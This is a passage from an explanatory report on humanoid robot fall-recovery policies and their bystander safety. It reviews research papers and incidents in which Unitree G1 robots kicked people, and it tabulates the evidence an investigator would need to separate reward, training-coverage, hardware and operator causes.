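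When the locomotion discriminator is active, it also receives the commanded speed as a fraction of the maximum. At half the maximum speed, its reference examples come equally from the walking and running clips. The style reward is −log(1 − D), with a weight of 0.5. A separate task reward covers the commanded speed, smoothness, posture, energy and falls.

On a real G1, the policy got up from face-up and face-down positions, walked and then ran, without a command to switch between these behaviours. It followed speeds of up to 1 metre per second in normal operation and up to 3 in a fast mode that an operator had to enable. The paper shows photographs of these recoveries but does not report a success rate or how fast the limbs moved. Imitating a person who gets up calmly should discourage thrashing, much as imitating a dog discouraged the A1 from vibrating its legs. But the recording of the person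 includes no bystander, so the style reward does not train the robot to wait until people have moved away.

In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also use motion priors that depend on the behaviour. They report that their policy got up in 96.80 per cent of trials, and recovered from pushes and returned to the commanded movement in 96.96 per cent. They demonstrated it on the Tiangong 3.0, which weighs 64.5 kilograms, while the G1 weighs 35. The lack of information about bystanders is more serious when a robot this heavy recovers automatically.

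### Research on safer falls

Research on robot falls has mostly aimed to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) adds a network that predicts a fall and a policy that then limits the damage. In reported tests on a G1, the policy spread the contact forces and shielded fragile parts. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that people protect the head first and may sacrifice an arm, whereas a robot has different fragile parts and may need different movements. A robot that throws out an arm to cushion its trunk could hit someone nearby.

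Some of this work could also help bystanders. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to prevent falls, soften impacts and get up, and reported lower impact forces on a G1. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a PM01 humanoid with soft padding survived more than thirty consecutive falls without visible damage, while an unpadded one broke after one or two. Padding may soften a blow to a person too, but these tests measured damage to the robot.

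Sensing the surroundings does not necessarily make recovery safe for people either. Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, gave a G1 a depth camera so that it could adapt its recovery to the terrain. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, trained a G1 to get up from under obstacles such as tables, rewarding it for reducing its overlap with the obstacle. It succeeded in 95 of 150 real attempts, sometimes by tipping the obstacle aside. Tipping an equipment case aside is acceptable, but the same reward could favour pushing away a person bending over the robot.

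### Two other kicks by G1 robots

In December 2025 a video showed a man in a motion-capture suit practising martial arts with a G1, which kicked him in the groin. The suit's sensors sent his movements directly to the robot, according to the Bosnian news site Avaz. Lam (2025) explains in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* that the robot copied a kick the man had just made. Futurism's *Hacky Sack* describes a delay of about a second between his movements and the robot's. In that time, a person walking at 1 metre per second can move a metre, which is enough to step into the path of the robot's copy of his kick.

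The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) links this kick to the risk of malfunctioning robots, in a summary labelled AI-generated. According to the other accounts, however, the system worked as designed. A learned policy may have kept the robot balanced, but the kick came from the man, and the reports give no sign that the system checked for people in the robot's path.

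The other G1 kicked a boy of about six in the abdomen at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, on 1 June 2026. It had been performing martial arts in a wig while children stood around it. According to 星岛头条 (Sing Tao Headline), in *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), it kept moving forward as it punched and kicked, then turned suddenly and struck him. A parent said the boy was all right. Park staff hung up on a reporter who asked about the incident.

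The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists remote operation among the systems allegedly involved. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) also mentions human handlers behind the robot, but gives no evidence of how they controlled it. Remote operation could mean that a person steered each movement or only pressed a button to start a stored routine. Either way, the robot may have performed the kick exactly as it had in training. So neither this incident nor the motion-capture kick shows by itself that a learned policy had met a situation missing from its training.

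Operator error has a firmer basis in another case, in which a Unitree robot knocked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025. 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek) reports in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) that the museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The museum is a party to the dispute, but its explanation is at least based on knowledge of what the operator did.

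### The evidence an investigator would need

Video shows a robot's movement but not the commands behind it. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) attributes thrashing by several humanoids to technical failures, so thrashing is not specific to get-up policies. Accident videos can also be staged. *宇树机器人在中国"失控打人"？* (新黄河 [New Yellow River], 2026) reports that an Indonesian marketing team admitted staging a video that supposedly showed a G1 out of control and hitting people in China.

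For the February accident, an investigator would first need the software version and a timed record of the active controller. If the get-up policy never started, Chen's explanation is wrong. The remaining evidence would help to separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Records needed | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward terms and weights, limits on torque and speed, the trained policy, simulated recoveries | The policy thrashes from familiar postures with nobody nearby and still earns a high reward |
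| Coverage | Starting postures, floor friction, pushes and holds used in training, the robot's pose and sensor readings during the fall | The policy gets up smoothly under training conditions but thrashes from this posture or when someone holds it |
| Hardware | Motor currents and temperatures, commanded and measured joint angles, sensor faults, lost messages | The motors did not carry out reasonable commands, or the policy received false readings |
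| Operator | Remote-control inputs, emergency-stop signals, instructions and training given to the operator | The operator started the wrong movement, or approached before stopping the robot as instructed |

The records should cover at least every decision the policy makes, which is 50 a second for HumanUP and HoST. An investigator could then recreate the fallen pose in simulation and run the policy with and without a man holding the robot. Repeating the test on a restrained real robot would help reveal errors in the simulator.

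More than one cause may apply. For example, a motor fault can make a robot move badly even if its policy is sound. In tests where HoST's motor torque cut out at random, the robot stood up in all three attempts when 15 per cent of the torque signals failed, but moved less smoothly than with fewer failures. At 20 per cent it failed in all three. The stop button may also have no effect even if an operator presses it in time. Hu (胡, 2026) reports in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* that after a robot injured a child in Linyi in March 2026, the rental company said its robots could not promptly interrupt a routine once they had received the command. In the same article, a lawyer points out that the police issue a formal finding of responsibility after a traffic accident, but robot accidents often lack a credible third party to do this.
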